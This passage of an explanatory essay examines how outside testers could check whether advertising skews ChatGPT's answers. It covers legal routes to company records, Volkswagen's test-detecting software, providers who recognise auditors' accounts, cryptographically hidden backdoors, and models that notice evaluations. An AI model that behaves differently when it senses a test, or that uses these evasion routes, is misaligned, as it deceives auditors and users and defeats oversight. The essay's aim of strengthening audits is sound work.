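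At OpenAI, too, people who work on ads work with those who build the chatbot. In a job notice titled *Software Engineer, Ad Formats*, the company seeks someone to "partner closely with Product, Design, and Research" on ads that feel native to ChatGPT. This is normal for a company that wants ads to fit its product, and it isn't evidence of bias. But it does mean that keeping the code separate doesn't show that the teams or their goals are separate.

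When asked whether the separation might weaken as the ad division gains power, Awan repeated OpenAI's usual argument about trust and its other sources of revenue, according to Stellar Moments' *OpenAI thinking behind ads ChatGPT*, an unsigned podcast summary. The argument has some merit. In 2019, ads brought in more than 80% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so a bad quarter for ads hurt the whole company. OpenAI depends less on ads for now, but its ad business is growing quickly.

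Another document from the case seems to weaken the argument from trust. Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling describes a 2020 Google study, which found that the company would not lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. Mehta also ruled that Google had a monopoly, whereas ChatGPT faces stronger competition. Still, a company that can measure how its users respond to lower quality can learn how far it could reduce quality before they leave.

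For ChatGPT, the equivalent evidence would be records of decisions about new models. An investigator could check whether the results managers review before a release include ad revenue, whether anyone's bonus depends on it, and what happened when a version improved answers but reduced clicks.

### Outside checks that OpenAI has arranged

OpenAI already lets other companies examine parts of its ad business, mainly for the benefit of advertisers. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) promised new ways to understand brand suitability, meaning whether an ad appears in a conversation that suits the brand. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, which check brand suitability across the web. These checks might detect a holiday ad below a conversation about a plane crash, but they would not test whether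 an advertiser influenced the answer above it.

OpenAI's plans for measuring sales come closer to what a test of independence needs. The company is exploring geographical experiments with the measurement firms Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. Such experiments typically run a campaign in some areas but not others, then compare purchases to estimate how many the ads caused. An auditor could use the same areas and dates to compare how often organic answers mention the brand.

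OpenAI gives advertisers only aggregate figures such as views and clicks, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, so an advertiser would struggle to make this comparison alone. OpenAI has the answers and could publish the comparison without revealing any conversation, much as Google published the results of its live watermark test.

### Who can demand the records

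In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, for example, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and another judge upheld the order in January 2026. Those conversations took place before ChatGPT had ads, but in a case about ads, a similar sample could be matched with records of the campaigns running at the time.

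Litigation is slow, however, and much of what a company hands over stays confidential. The 2019 Google emails became public more than four years after they were written. A lawsuit also needs legal grounds, which are difficult for users to establish if they can't tell whether an ad affected their answers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can demand documents and testimony when it investigates a possibly deceptive claim, without waiting for a private lawsuit. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for factual marketing claims before they make them. The FTC could therefore ask OpenAI what evidence it had when it first said that ads do not influence answers.

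The FTC has pursued a false claim of independence before. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told readers that payments from companies did not affect its ratings. In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU sold companies higher rankings and ratings, and LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle. LendEDU's promise closely resembled OpenAI's, but the evidence was easier to interpret because selling rankings leaves contracts and invoices, which training a model on engagement might not.

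The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it sent such orders to OpenAI and six other companies for a study of companion chatbots, and asked how they make money from users' engagement. The study was about children and teenagers rather than ads in answers, but the FTC could use the same power to ask about advertising. In January 2026, before ChatGPT carried ads, Senator Edward Markey sent OpenAI and other AI companies questions about advertising in chatbots. Companies may answer such a letter publicly, but they are not required to.

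The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to internal data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold.

Once the Commission has designated a service and its obligations have begun, researchers can apply for data through a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, and their project must concern a systemic risk, such as harm to consumers or to public debate. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. Researchers studying ads might ask for records of which campaigns were running and how often answers named the advertisers. The Commission has stronger legal powers,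 including ordering access to a company's databases and algorithms.

A designated service that carries ads must also publish a searchable archive of them, with the advertiser, the dates and the main targeting criteria. Outside testers could use this archive instead of the incomplete counts that marketing firms now collect, and could much more easily compare a brand's advertising with its mentions in the answers. Companies do not always comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because of defects in its ad archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data.

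## When the provider can recognise the test

Outside tests work only if ChatGPT treats the testers' accounts like everyone else's. If OpenAI could recognise those accounts, it could stop ads from influencing their answers while still letting ads influence other users' answers. Comparing test accounts with and without ads would then show no effect, however large the sample. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but Volkswagen did something similar for years. Software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

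### The cars that passed in the laboratory

Official emissions tests in the US put a car on rollers in a laboratory and run it through a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised these conditions. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) notice of violation, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering wheel is a clue because a car on rollers can cover miles without anyone turning it. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

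Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same clean result every time. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that the evidence came from road tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured cars' emissions on the road. Two Volkswagens that had passed the laboratory test emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the excess.

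The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that helped very little. It admitted the real cause in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator CARB, covers four-cylinder cars from model year 2009 onwards. In November, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), Volkswagen told the agency that its 3.0-litre diesels from model year 2009 onwards had the same problem.

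For a chatbot, the equivalent of a laboratory test is any setting the company knows to be a test, such as a special connection for auditors or an announced inspection, while the equivalent of a road test is the ordinary app, with real users, their saved memories and whatever ads they happen to get. Even in the ordinary app, the company can easily pick out 100 test accounts that open on the same day, share a network and send the same 50 questions at regular intervals. It can also read a registered plan that lists the prompts, unless the tester asks the registry to keep the plan sealed until the data are collected or publishes only its hash.

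A company can also clean up whatever the testers are going to look at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters uncovered in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam ads, and Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used. It then ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found, which made the library look cleaner without the expense of checking every advertiser. A chatbot company could do the same with a published list of test prompts by correcting only the answers to those prompts.

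### Comparing the laboratory with the road

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on a single official channel cannot detect this kind of manipulation. If some set of answers would pass the audit, the company can supply those answers, which look just like an honest company's. The auditor needs a second source that the company does not control, and the paper proposes the ordinary user interface.

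The two sources need not match perfectly. Suppose an auditor asks the same 200 shopping questions through both and records which brand comes first. If the company is honest, chance and harmless technical differences might produce a different brand 10% of the time, or in about 20 cases. If the company alters 10% of the answers it gives to auditors, the expected rate of disagreement rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, or 36 cases. An auditor who flags a company at 28 or more disagreements would catch this tampering more than 90% of the time and wrongly flag an honest company less than 5% of the time.

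The auditor has to estimate the 10% rate of harmless disagreement independently. If the company could persuade the auditor that 18% was normal, the 36 disagreements would look harmless. Estimating this rate is difficult for chatbots, because Wang and colleagues found large differences between chat interfaces and APIs that they could not fully explain.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried the method on a simulated company whose model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men. The company could pass a fairness audit by altering the predictions it showed the auditor. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checking, the method detected the alteration 70% of the time.

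### One prompt in 100,000

A company that wants to avoid detection doesn't have to recognise testers if it confines the leak to prompts that they are unlikely to send. Suppose ads influence the answer to one prompt in 100,000, and a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use. Each prompt misses the leak with probability 0.99999, so the chance that all of them miss it is

0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

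The leak therefore survives the test about 90% of the time.

| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss the leak | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 |

Even these numbers make detection look easier than it is, because a tester who tries an affected prompt still has to repeat it many times, with ads on and off, to see a difference.

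A leak this rare would still affect 10,000 of every billion answers, which could be worth a lot of money if they all went to people choosing a mortgage. But a leak concentrated in a profitable topic is also easier to find. If mortgage questions make up one prompt in 200 and contain the whole leak, it affects one mortgage question in 500. A sample of 10,000 mortgage questions would almost certainly include some affected ones, with about 20 on average. Testers should therefore sample heavily from the topics where influence would be most profitable, although that does not help with a trigger they would never think of.

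### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

Tschantz and colleagues' theorem implies that a tester can't be certain a system has no leak, because the tester can't try every input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result about deliberate concealment. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application, for instance by changing the last digits of the requested amount.

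The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with a matching public key can check:

1. The firm adds a signature check that runs alongside the normal model.
2. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model works as usual.
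4. The firm sells applicants the small changes that turn their applications into validly signed ones.

The bank can test the model with any applications it likes, but without the secret key it has no feasible way to find one on which the altered model and the original disagree.

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these exist, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that someone with the key alters the input. Reading the model's code might reveal the signature check. But under further cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor in two simple types of neural network even from someone who has all the weights and training data.

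The theorems cover models that sort inputs into categories, not chatbots, and they require the triggering inputs to be vanishingly rare in normal use. They therefore don't show that a chatbot could hide a bias towards advertisers that appears when ordinary people ask ordinary questions. But a chatbot's provider assembles the prompt. If the construction carries over to language models, the provider could add the trigger, a signed string, to the hidden part of ordinary users' prompts and leave it out for auditors. Auditors who received the model without those prompts could question it for years and find nothing, while anyone whose account the provider did not recognise as an auditor's would get the altered answers. An audit inside the company therefore has to cover the complete prompts from real users' conversations as well as the model.

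Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest disabling backdoors without finding them, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the results. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, so a firm that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

### Audits that allow for a later change

A company can also behave well during the audit and change its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked when an audit's result would remain valid anyway. They assume that the company must keep giving the same answers to the questions the auditor asked, since the auditor could ask them again, but may change everything else. Let *μ*(*h*) be the quantity of interest for a model *h*, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, and let *m* be the auditor's estimate. The audit is manipulation-proof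 if

|*μ*(*h*) − *m*| ≤ *ε*

for every model *h* that the company might switch to without contradicting a recorded answer.

Random sampling can give an accurate estimate without meeting this standard. If an auditor checks a random half of one group's cases, the company can later reverse its decisions on the other half and change that group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can sometimes do much better. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a sponsor's product whenever it costs less than a fixed limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. The auditor can find the limit with ten questions by halving the range each time. The company then can't change the rule without contradicting one of its answers.

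With a large model, an auditor gains nothing by choosing the questions carefully. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the questions protects against later changes better than random sampling, because the auditor can't use one answer to predict the others. They argue that regulators need more than black-box access.

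Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room the company keeps. Their formula also fits advertising. Imagine 1,000 products from advertisers and 1,000 from other companies, with an assistant that recommends half of each group. To favour advertisers as much as possible, the provider would start recommending the advertisers' other 500 products and drop the 500 recommended products of their rivals, which makes *N* = 1,000 possible changes. If the auditor can check *B* products and the larger group has *s* members, the provider can still open a gap of at least

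(*N* − *B*) / *s*.

With 400 checks, the gap is (1,000 − 400) / 1,000, or 60 percentage points, even if the auditor uses every check on a product that the provider would want to change. If the auditor picks the 400 at random from all 2,000, about half fall on other products and the gap can reach 80 points. A real chatbot accepts far more than 2,000 questions, so any audit covers a negligible share of them.

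The provider can exploit this leeway fully only if it knows which questions the auditor selected. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) propose a way to hide this selection. The provider first answers a large set of questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves some of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones.

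In an ordinary audit of 400 yes-or-no decisions, split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide bias that is one percentage point over the limit by changing two answers. If the auditor secretly selects the 400 from a set of 2,000, the provider has to change ten answers to bring the whole set down to the limit, and more to be confident of passing on any selection. The auditor also includes some check questions whose true answers are known, for example from the public service. In simulations, the secret selection often about doubled the chance that a check question would expose the manipulation, but it helped little when one group was very small. With a chatbot, a mismatch on a check question would be weaker evidence, because honest answers also vary.

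### When the model notices the test

A model can also react to a test without its provider planning for it to do so. In its automated audits, Anthropic looks for signs that a model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a choice. It found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

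A model can recognise a test without changing its answers. In a post, cheema makes this distinction and argues that Anthropic has published too little about how, and how much, recognising a test changes its models' behaviour. In a test of commercial influence, a model that suspects it is being tested might be more scrupulous than usual, for example by disclosing a sponsorship that it would not mention to a customer. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. If both arms contain the same artificial-looking questions, the model may ignore a commercial instruction in the "ads on" arm, and the difference that exists in normal use won't appear in the results.

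A provider would identify testers mainly by their accounts and networks, whereas a model has to rely on the text it receives, so avoiding detection by both requires disguised accounts and networks as well as naturally worded prompts. To check whether the model reacts to artificial prompts, a tester can plant a commercial instruction and randomly present the same request either in a real user's words or in the style of a benchmark. If the answers to benchmark-style prompts favour the sponsor less, tests that use such prompts probably understate the influence on real users.

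### Making tests harder to recognise

The simplest precaution is to use accounts that look ordinary. Testers can open them over several months, use different networks and devices, type at a human pace and mix the test questions with everyday ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend similar measures. But testers can't be sure that the provider hasn't recognised the accounts, and studies with simulated accounts, like the one by Lurie and her colleagues, have the same weakness. Comparing the test accounts with those of a few real users can help. If the real users see ads three times as often, the company's systems are treating the test accounts differently, perhaps only because of a bot filter.

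Conversations donated by real users need no disguise, because the accounts, questions and histories are genuine. Donated conversations alone can't show what the answers would have been without ads, but volunteers can also take part in an experiment. In 2022, Mozilla published one with 22,722 people who had installed its browser extension, which randomly varied what happened when they asked YouTube to stop recommending a video. A similar extension could choose at random each month whether to opt a volunteer's ChatGPT account out of ads. Volunteers are not typical users, however, and their chats may contain medical details or other people's secrets. The company might also detect the extension.

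Repeating a test without notice makes it risky for a provider to behave well only during an audit. Suppose a provider stopped advertising or other objectives from affecting answers for the two weeks around an announced audit. A test on a random day of the year would fall within those two weeks only about 4% of the time. Repeating the old questions shows only whether the answers to those questions have changed, so the tester should add new ones from the same undisclosed pool. Even then, a change in the answers could come from an ordinary model update.

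The provider could remove that excuse by publicly committing to a fixed model version. It would publish a hash of the weights and the standing instructions, and announce every replacement. Proving that the committed model wrote a given answer would also require hardware attestation or a proof of inference. Any backdoor in the model would remain while the version stayed fixed, and search results and ad campaigns would still change every day.

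Testing is easier when testers don't have to fear legal action, but fake accounts and automated questions often breach a service's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms to study discrimination is not in itself a crime under the country's main anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers. A legal safe harbour could protect testers who follow rules on privacy and security. Testers should register with a regulator or another independent body, because registering with the provider would identify the accounts that need to stay hidden. Even with a safe harbour, a company could still answer test accounts differently from others.

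### How many people would have to keep quiet

The main argument against worrying about deliberate evasion is that too many people would have to keep the secret. Anyone who wrote, reviewed or maintained the code that recognises testers could go to a journalist or a regulator. The legal risk is also severe. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and two of its employees went to prison there. A company that deliberately deceived auditors would also find it very hard to describe a false promise as an honest mistake.

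This argument is stronger when more people know the secret. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of speaking out in any year, independently of the others. The probability that ten people keep the secret for six years is then 0.99^60, or about 55%. For 100 people, it is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. Selling hidden favours in ChatGPT's answers would probably involve salespeople, advertisers and invoices, so it would be closer to the 100-person case. A small team that wanted to protect a revenue target could be closer to the ten-person case, because no advertiser would have to know.

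Volkswagen kept its software secret for years, and the penalties came too late to deter it. In August 2015, one employee defied instructions and told California's regulators about the software. By then the road measurements were more than a year old, and the regulators were demanding an explanation.

Milder forms of evasion need less secrecy because the people involved may not think of them as deception. Staff who delete scam ads that a regulator is about to find are also removing scams, and engineers who block suspicious accounts are fighting spam. For a company like OpenAI, such unequal treatment seems more likely than organised fraud, and it can distort a test just as badly. Testers can guard against both by using ordinary-looking accounts and volunteers' conversations, without having to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive.
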